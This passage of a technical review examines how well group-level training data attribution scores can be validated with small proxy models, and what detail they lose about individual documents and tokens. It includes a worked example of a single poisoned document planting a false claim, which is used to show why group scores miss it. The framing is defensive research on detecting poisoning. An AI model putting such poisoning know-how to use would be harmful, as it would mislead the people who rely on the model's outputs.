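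A direct test is to split each website's photographs into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves and retrain without each half in turn. The halves have the same size and source, so a difference between their effects would show that the scores help distinguish between photographs from the same website. With 20 websites and 10 seeds, this takes 400 training runs in addition to the 10 on the full data. The test covers only one coarse division of each website, so it doesn't confirm the scores of individual photographs.

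### Checking on a small model

A team that can't retrain its large model 210 times may be able to retrain a small one that many times. Language model developers commonly choose training data by training small proxy models on each candidate. Ai2, the research institute where much of the DataDecide work was done, describes using smaller runs this way before scaling up the best options.

Some substitutes require no retraining. Quirke and colleagues provide a set of synthetic facts and test whether attribution scores retrieve the training texts that logically imply each fact. The test works for models of any size, but it measures retrieval, and a text can imply a fact without having changed the model much.

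DataDecide is the most thorough test of whether small retrainings predict large ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 text corpora under three seeds, with 100 tokens per parameter. They completed all the runs at 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third seeds after a quarter of the target model's compute budget. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether results from smaller models correctly predicted which corpus gave higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

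Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%. Training these models takes about 2% as much compute as training the largest ones, since they have fewer parameters and see fewer tokens. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8 if the results are roughly normally distributed, but it still leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order.

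Some of those errors are probably harmless. For some corpora, accuracy on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, even at the largest size. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When two corpora differ by less than that, it is uncertain which is better, and choosing the worse one lowers accuracy only slightly.

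Predictability varied greatly between benchmarks. ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions, was predictable with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target models used. For BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the target models. Magnusson and colleagues explain such differences by comparing the variation between seeds with the spread between corpora. This is the same comparison as the noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$, with corpora in place of random subsets.

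Changing the query could help. When the researchers measured the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, two programming benchmarks went from nearly unpredictable to about 80% predictable, but two mathematics benchmarks did not improve. So before concluding that a proxy is too small, a team should try a query that changes smoothly with the model's predictions.

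Results from small models can also be wrong because one corpus may be better for small models and another for large ones. More seeds won't fix this. Magnusson and colleagues saw the performance trends of different corpora cross frequently, although they found it hard to separate true crossings from noise. They also fitted curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolated them, which could in principle predict a crossing. None of the eight versions of this method that they tried led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

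The 80% may be too optimistic for our purposes. Only four of the 25 corpora were made by leaving sources out of a larger one: Dolma 1.7 without its code, without its code and mathematics, without its Reddit posts, and without its Flan instruction data. Most of the others differ in their origin or filtering, and such corpora may differ more than two versions of one corpus that each lack a single source. Every model of a given size also saw the same number of tokens, so leaving out Reddit meant replacing it with more of everything else rather than only removing it.

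Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that training data affected small and large models similarly across an even larger gap in compute. They trained language models on ten text distributions, six from single sources and four produced by data-selection methods, and compared the losses of small models with those of a 760-million-parameter model on six test sets. Losses generally correlated highly even for models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train. For the smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was lower on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

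Small models were informative even on some benchmarks where they answered no better than chance, because their losses still changed with the training data in the same way as the large model's. However, each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only ten distributions. Comparing whole sources such as Wikipedia with each other is again easier than detecting the removal of one.

The same study suggests that scores for single examples can also transfer between model sizes, so the use of small proxy models is not an advantage specific to groups. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from small image networks and tested them against the outputs of the largest network. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. Matlin and colleagues describe a similar result for text, in which researchers used a 160-million-parameter model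 to find tokens that contributed to toxic output. Suppressing those tokens also reduced toxicity in models with up to 1 billion parameters. But the larger models trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show that the method would find the right tokens in a new corpus.

### How the proxy's settings change the ranking

A small model's ranking of data sources may depend on its training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM was better at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. Developers usually tune the learning rate for the data they have chosen, so Wang and colleagues argue that corpora should be compared with each at its own tuned settings.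 Both the expected value $F(S)$ and the true effect of a group therefore depend on the training settings as well as the data.

Their remedy is to train the proxy with a tiny learning rate. They tested it by comparing how the small GPT-2 model and a tuned 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 23 versions of pretraining data. At a standard rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the two models ranked the versions very differently. With the tiny rate, which the paper gives as $10^{-5}$ in one place and $10^{-6}$ in another, the rank correlation rose above 0.95, though even a correlation of 0.95 would leave roughly 25 of the 253 pairs of versions in the wrong order.

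The explanation comes from a single step of gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\,\nabla L_{\text{train}},$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. At a tiny rate, only the first term matters, and it measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient. At ordinary rates, the curvature term can reverse the order of two corpora. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of wide network, that a sufficiently small rate preserves the order of the corpora's best achievable losses.

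This remedy may not be suitable for checking attribution scores, though. The first term is the same product of gradients that TracIn uses, and it adds up exactly over examples, while the interactions between examples are in the curvature term. Training a proxy at a tiny learning rate would therefore remove much of the error that makes summed scores fail. Such a proxy could rank websites well and still be too easy a test for a method that sums gradient products.

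### From the small model to the large one

Suppose a team computes group scores on a small model, finds that they correlate at 0.8 with that model's retrained effects, and knows from other work that the small and large models' effects also correlate at 0.8. If the two sources of disagreement are unrelated, the scores correlate with the large model's effects at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. But if they are related, which they may be, that correlation could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. (These limits are $0.64 \pm 0.36$, where 0.36 is $1 - 0.8^2$.) Scores that do well in a check on the small model may therefore still predict the large model's effects poorly.

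The team could instead validate the method on the small model and then compute new scores on the large model. This assumes that the method is about as accurate at both sizes, which is different from assuming that data have similar effects at both sizes. The studies of proxy training don't test the first assumption for groups of data.

The small retrainings are also an alternative to the scores they are meant to check. At DataDecide's sizes, training the 150-million-parameter model 20 times, each time without a different one of 20 sources, would take about half as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model, and would rank the sources directly. An attribution method computed on the large model is worth using only if it does better than that ranking, so agreeing with it isn't enough.

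A failed check on a small model is more informative than a successful one. Matlin and colleagues note that when a data change suggested by attribution fails to help, either the idea about the data was wrong or the attribution method estimated the influence badly. Retraining small models can separate these explanations because it measures the effects that the method was supposed to predict. If the scores don't match the results of retraining small models without each group under many seeds, the team has little reason to rely on the method for a model it can train only once.

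## What a group score hides about its members

A group score describes only the group as a whole, even if it passes every retraining check. A score's *precision* (how little it varies from run to run) is easy to confuse with its *resolution* (how small a unit it describes). Grouping examples can improve precision, but it always reduces resolution.

### One poisoned document among 1,000

Suppose a source holds 1,000 documents and someone has planted a false claim in one of them. The query is the model's log-odds for that claim. Each ordinary document has an expected score of 0.001, and the poisoned one has an expected score of 0.011. Every score has independent estimator noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

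The source's summed score is then about 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.032. It varies by only 3% between runs, whereas an ordinary document's score varies by 100%. The poisoned document's score is ten standard deviations above its neighbours' average, but it raises the sum by only about 0.01, a third of the sum's standard deviation. In general, a document whose score differs from the average by $d$ standard deviations of noise shifts the sum of a group of $m$ by only $d/\sqrt{m}$ of the sum's standard deviations.

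A team with only the source's score can't tell that anything is wrong. Even if the team learned of the problem another way, it could use the score only to act on all 1,000 documents at once.

Reporting the spread of the members' scores next to their sum recovers some of this information. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that a group score near zero can come from uniformly weak members or from strong ones that cancel. They measure what the sum leaves out as half the variance of the members' scores. In a logistic regression and two neural networks, random groups with more spread also tended to have larger errors in their summed scores. (They measured the error against an approximation to retraining that keeps the model close to its original state, so training noise played no part.)

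The spread of scores is less useful when a single document is responsible. The poisoned document raises the variance of the scores in its source by only about 10%. The highest score is a clearer sign, because it is about 0.011, while the highest of 1,000 ordinary documents would usually be near 0.004. Both measures require a score for every document, so a method that computes only the group's combined gradient can't provide them.

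### What happened as groups grew

The main experiment on group size is still *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, from 2024, in which Ley and colleagues used combined gradients to score groups of between 1 and 1,024 examples. They used image, text and credit-application data, and formed the groups in four ways:

- at random
- by K-means clustering of the raw inputs, which gathers examples that lie close together
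- by K-means clustering of the trained network's internal representations
- by K-means clustering of gradients, taken with respect to the activations just before the final classification layer

The scores were tested by removing the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data, one group after another, and retraining. A larger fall in test accuracy meant the scores had found more important data. Groups formed by clustering gradients did best. Removing these groups, in sizes of 4, 16 and 64, lowered accuracy about as much as removing examples scored individually, and the groups took far less time to score.

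This is good evidence that scoring small clusters of similar examples works almost as well as scoring each example separately when the task is to remove a lot of data. But removing that much data is an easy test of how much detail group scores lose. A fifth of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 photographs, or about 156 groups of 64, so a few unimportant photographs in each group make little difference to the result.

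The highest-scoring random groups of 64 contained roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative scores, while the top gradient cluster contained only positive ones. If all scores had the same size and random signs, the best of about 900 random groups would have around 45 positive members and 19 negative ones. Because the actual split was nearly even, a few members with large scores probably put these groups at the top. Removing the groups would have removed many helpful examples along with the harmful ones.

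Finding mislabelled data requires finer-grained scores. Ley and colleagues changed some training labels at random, then checked the examples, starting with the lowest-scoring groups. They plotted the share of wrong labels found against the share of data checked and reported the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for checking in random order. The table gives some of their results for gradient clusters. "Fisher" and "LiSSA" are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian in influence functions.

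| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Fisher | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| Credit applications, Fisher | 0.604 | 0.582 | 0.552 | 0.495 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSSA | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.685 |

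On QNLI, detection was better with groups of 4 than with single examples, but groups of 256 were almost useless. The paper covers 18 combinations of data, model and method, excluding TRAK, which stayed near 0.5 throughout. Groups of 256 did better than single examples in only three of the 18, and one of those three was close to 0.5 at both sizes.

Reducing noise in group scores can't make up for groups that are too large. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect ranking of single examples gives an area of 0.95 under the curve that plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of data checked. For random groups of 256, even perfect group scores would give only about 0.55, because nearly every group holds a similar share of wrong labels.

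Gradient clusters can do better if they group mislabelled examples together. When a network still recognises a frog in a photograph labelled "truck", the gradient is very different from that of a correctly labelled frog. On CIFAR-10, the clustering itself may therefore have helped detect the wrong labels, which would explain the small gains even if averaging over groups did not reduce noise.

### Do the pruning gains show less noise?

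The most striking results in favour of grouping come from pruning, where Ley and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring data and retrained on the rest. The table compares accuracy after removing 75% of the data by single scores and by group scores; higher is better here. Each group held 256 examples for the credit applications and 1,024 for the other kinds of data.

| Data | TracIn | Influence, Fisher | Influence, LiSSA |
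|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4% → 87.5% | 86.9% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| MNIST | 85.8% → 96.1% | 95.6% → 95.9% | 92.6% → 95.9% |
| QNLI | 46.4% → 83.3% | 75.2% → 82.7% | not reported |
| Credit applications (logistic regression) | 47.9% → 71.6% | 42.5% → 72.6% | 47.9% → 71.6% |

The single scores led to accuracies of 42.5% and 47.9% on a task with two answers. Noise alone, which grouping could average out, can't explain results this bad. If the single scores were pure noise, removing the lowest-scoring 75% of the credit applications would be the same as removing a random 75%, and a logistic regression trained on the remaining quarter should still do better than a coin flip. The scores must therefore have selected a systematically bad quarter.

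That quarter was probably unbalanced. Pruning by TracIn gave exactly 47.9% for the logistic regression and for two different neural networks, with every seed. This would happen if all three models had learned to give the same answer for every application. A ranking by influence on overall test loss can easily favour one kind of example. Similarly, Heo and colleagues got worse results with the highest-scoring fine-tuning examples than with random ones.

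Grouping may have helped by preventing such a skew. Each large group that survives pruning keeps many examples in the data, whatever their individual scores, and this could leave the remaining data more balanced. The grouped results also hardly depend on the attribution method. On CIFAR-10, the three methods gave 87.5%, 87.6% and 87.5% with group scores, while their results with single-example scores ranged from 74.4% to 86.9%. We would expect such similar grouped results if the scores no longer had much effect on which examples remained, but the three methods might instead have agreed on which groups were useful.

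The paper reports neither a random-pruning baseline, which would largely settle the question, nor the class balance of the remaining data. Two sets of retraining runs would be enough, one on a random quarter of the data and another with the group scores shuffled among the same groups. If both reached about 87.5% on CIFAR-10, the group scores would have contributed nothing. Without these runs, the pruning gains are evidence that single scores from these methods are dangerous for pruning, but only weak evidence that group scores are informative.

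### Tokens inside a document

A document is itself a group of tokens, so a single document's score can also hide how much each token contributes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents about made-up functions that each return a constant answer, then asked the model for those answers. An attribution method should give its highest scores to the documents about the function in the question. In one version of the experiment, they added an equal number of distractors, which were single lines that copied the question's wording but described a different function.

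The clearest example had 50 documents for each of 50 functions and used Grad-Dot, which scores a document by the dot product of its gradient and the question's gradient. For each question, the researchers measured the share of the right documents that ranked in the top 50.

- With the usual document score, the share was 1%.
- Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30%.
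- Changing the loss used for the gradients, but keeping all the tokens, raised it to 35%.
- Making both changes raised it to 100%.

The new loss was the negative log-odds of the correct token. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the log-odds loss. When the model has learned a fact so well that $p = 0.99$, this factor is 0.01, so under cross-entropy the tokens that taught the model the fact can contribute almost nothing to the document's score.

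The usual score is an average over tokens, not a sum, which matters because the distractors had only about 12 tokens each and the real documents about 240. The next table shows the choices separately for the version with distractors. Its figures are the share of correct documents found, averaged over several settings for the number of documents per function.

| Method and loss | Mean over all tokens | Sum over all tokens | Mean of top 10 tokens |
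|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot, cross-entropy | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

EK-FAC with cross-entropy is the best example of a sum that hides the signal, since keeping only ten tokens doubled the share of documents found. With the log-odds loss, the sum already found most of the documents, and the main mistake was taking the mean, which favours short documents.

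Keeping only the ten highest token scores also has a length bias, but in the opposite direction, favoring long documents. If token scores were pure noise, the ten highest of 240 would average about 2.1 standard deviations above zero, but the ten highest of 12 only about 0.3. This bias helped the method here because the distractors were the short documents. It can't explain the whole gain, though, since top-ten scoring also raised EK-FAC with cross-entropy from 0.59 to 0.89 when there were no distractors and all the documents were of similar length.

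These results, like the synthetic-fact test from Quirke and colleagues, measure retrieval, not true effects. Yu and colleagues also tested removal and retraining on FTRACE-TREX, a collection of about 1.6 million short training examples. For 50 facts, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples and retrained with eight seeds. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy on those facts by 30 percentage points with cross-entropy and 44 with the log-odds loss. Keeping only ten tokens increased these drops by 4 and 2 points, respectively.

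Removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The examples that mattered most were therefore mostly ones a person would not have picked. A method could perfectly identify the documents a person would pick and still predict the effect of removal badly. Top-ten scoring is a promising way to locate concentrated evidence inside a document, but it doesn't estimate $\Delta_G$.

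Different ways of combining scores emphasise different members. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) derives a higher-order version of group influence that gives more weight to members whose effects are close to the group's overall effect. This weighting seems suited to a group whose members influence the model in a similar direction, but it would do little to expose one poisoned document unlike the rest of the group.

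### The same data in different groups

Group scores also depend on where someone draws the boundaries. Suppose two websites each contain articles and readers' comments, with these summed scores:

| | Articles | Comments | Website total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Website B | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total by type | +9 | −9 | 0 |

The data seem to have no effect when grouped by website, but grouping them by type shows one very helpful group and one very harmful one. Both groupings sum the same four numbers correctly, and averaging over more seeds would not remove the difference. The choice of grouping should depend on the decision being made, so a team that can filter out comments needs the scores by type.

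Choi and colleagues split a random tenth of the MNIST training images into two clusters of images with similar gradients and estimated each cluster's effect on the loss for each digit. For several digits, the two effects had opposite signs. Across 100 such groups, the two clusters' patterns of effects were usually unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03, so strong opposition was not typical.

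Knowing the clusters also improved the estimates. For a logistic regression that lost 30% of its training data, fitting a separate weight to each cluster's contribution explained 94.5% of the variance in the reference effects, compared with 89.1% for rescaling the whole group's estimate by one factor.

Clusters based on a trained network add another kind of instability. A network trained with a different seed has different representations and gradients, so the clusters will change, and a score for "cluster 7" in one run may have no counterpart in the next. Clustering and scoring with the same network also groups examples that share that network's errors. A team can avoid both problems by clustering once with a separate network and using the same clusters in every run. Groups defined by source, such as by website, have fixed membership, which is an advantage even when they are less uniform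 than clusters.

Trying many partitions and reporting the most striking group is risky too, because some groups will stand out by chance. The team should choose its groups before looking at the scores, or confirm the result with new training runs.

### Scoring groups first and then their members

One compromise is to score the groups, keep those with the highest scores, and score only their members one by one. This can find the poisoned document only if its group scores high enough to be kept.

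Take a million documents, with the same noise as before and one poisoned document that stands out by ten standard deviations. To isolate the effect of group size, assume all the other documents have equal true scores. The first step keeps the top 1% of groups, which together hold 10,000 documents.

| Group size | Shift in the poisoned group's score, in standard deviations | Chance that the group is kept | Scores computed in both steps |
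|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 80% | 110,000 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2% | 11,000 |

With whole sources of 1,000 documents, the first step is barely better than choosing 1% of them at random. Groups of ten keep most of the chance of success with about a ninth as many scores. Averaging over ten models would give groups of 100 the same 80% chance, but the team would have to compute ten times as many scores in the first step. Real groups also differ in their ordinary content, which makes a single culprit harder to notice than the table suggests.

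The method works much better when the harm is spread through a source. If all 1,000 of its documents scored 0.001 above the average, the source's score would be 32 standard deviations above average. Scoring in two steps is therefore a sensible way to look for bad sources, but it works poorly for finding single bad documents in large, mixed ones. It will also miss a source if the scores of its helpful and harmful documents cancel out.

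Scoring groups may reduce computing time by less than it reduces the number of scores. Ley and colleagues found that a combined gradient takes about as long to compute as a gradient for one example, but only if the whole group fits into one batch. A group of 1,000 long documents won't fit, so the computer has to process them in many batches.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) arranges documents in a hierarchy of clusters to filter text by quality. A language model's quality ratings varied less within clusters at lower levels of the hierarchy, so a low-level cluster's average is a better estimate of each member's rating. For two-step attribution, this suggests splitting a large source into smaller clusters before the first step, although documents of similar quality may not have similar effects on a query.

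*Hierarchical BM25* (2026) describes a keyword search that first selects clusters and then ranks the documents in them. If the search used separate statistics for each cluster, two documents with identical keyword counts could get scores that differed by a factor of 1.6. Using statistics from the whole collection removed the discrepancy. Similarly, if attribution used a separate Hessian for each selected group, scores from different groups would be on different scales. Ranking the documents within the selected groups should therefore use one Hessian computed from all the data.

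The second step should also use models that played no part in the first. Groups rank highest partly because their errors happen to be positive, and scoring their members with the same models would repeat those errors. The team can score a random sample of documents from the rejected groups. If many of them have high scores, the first step is discarding too much, but a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss a single poisoned document in a million.
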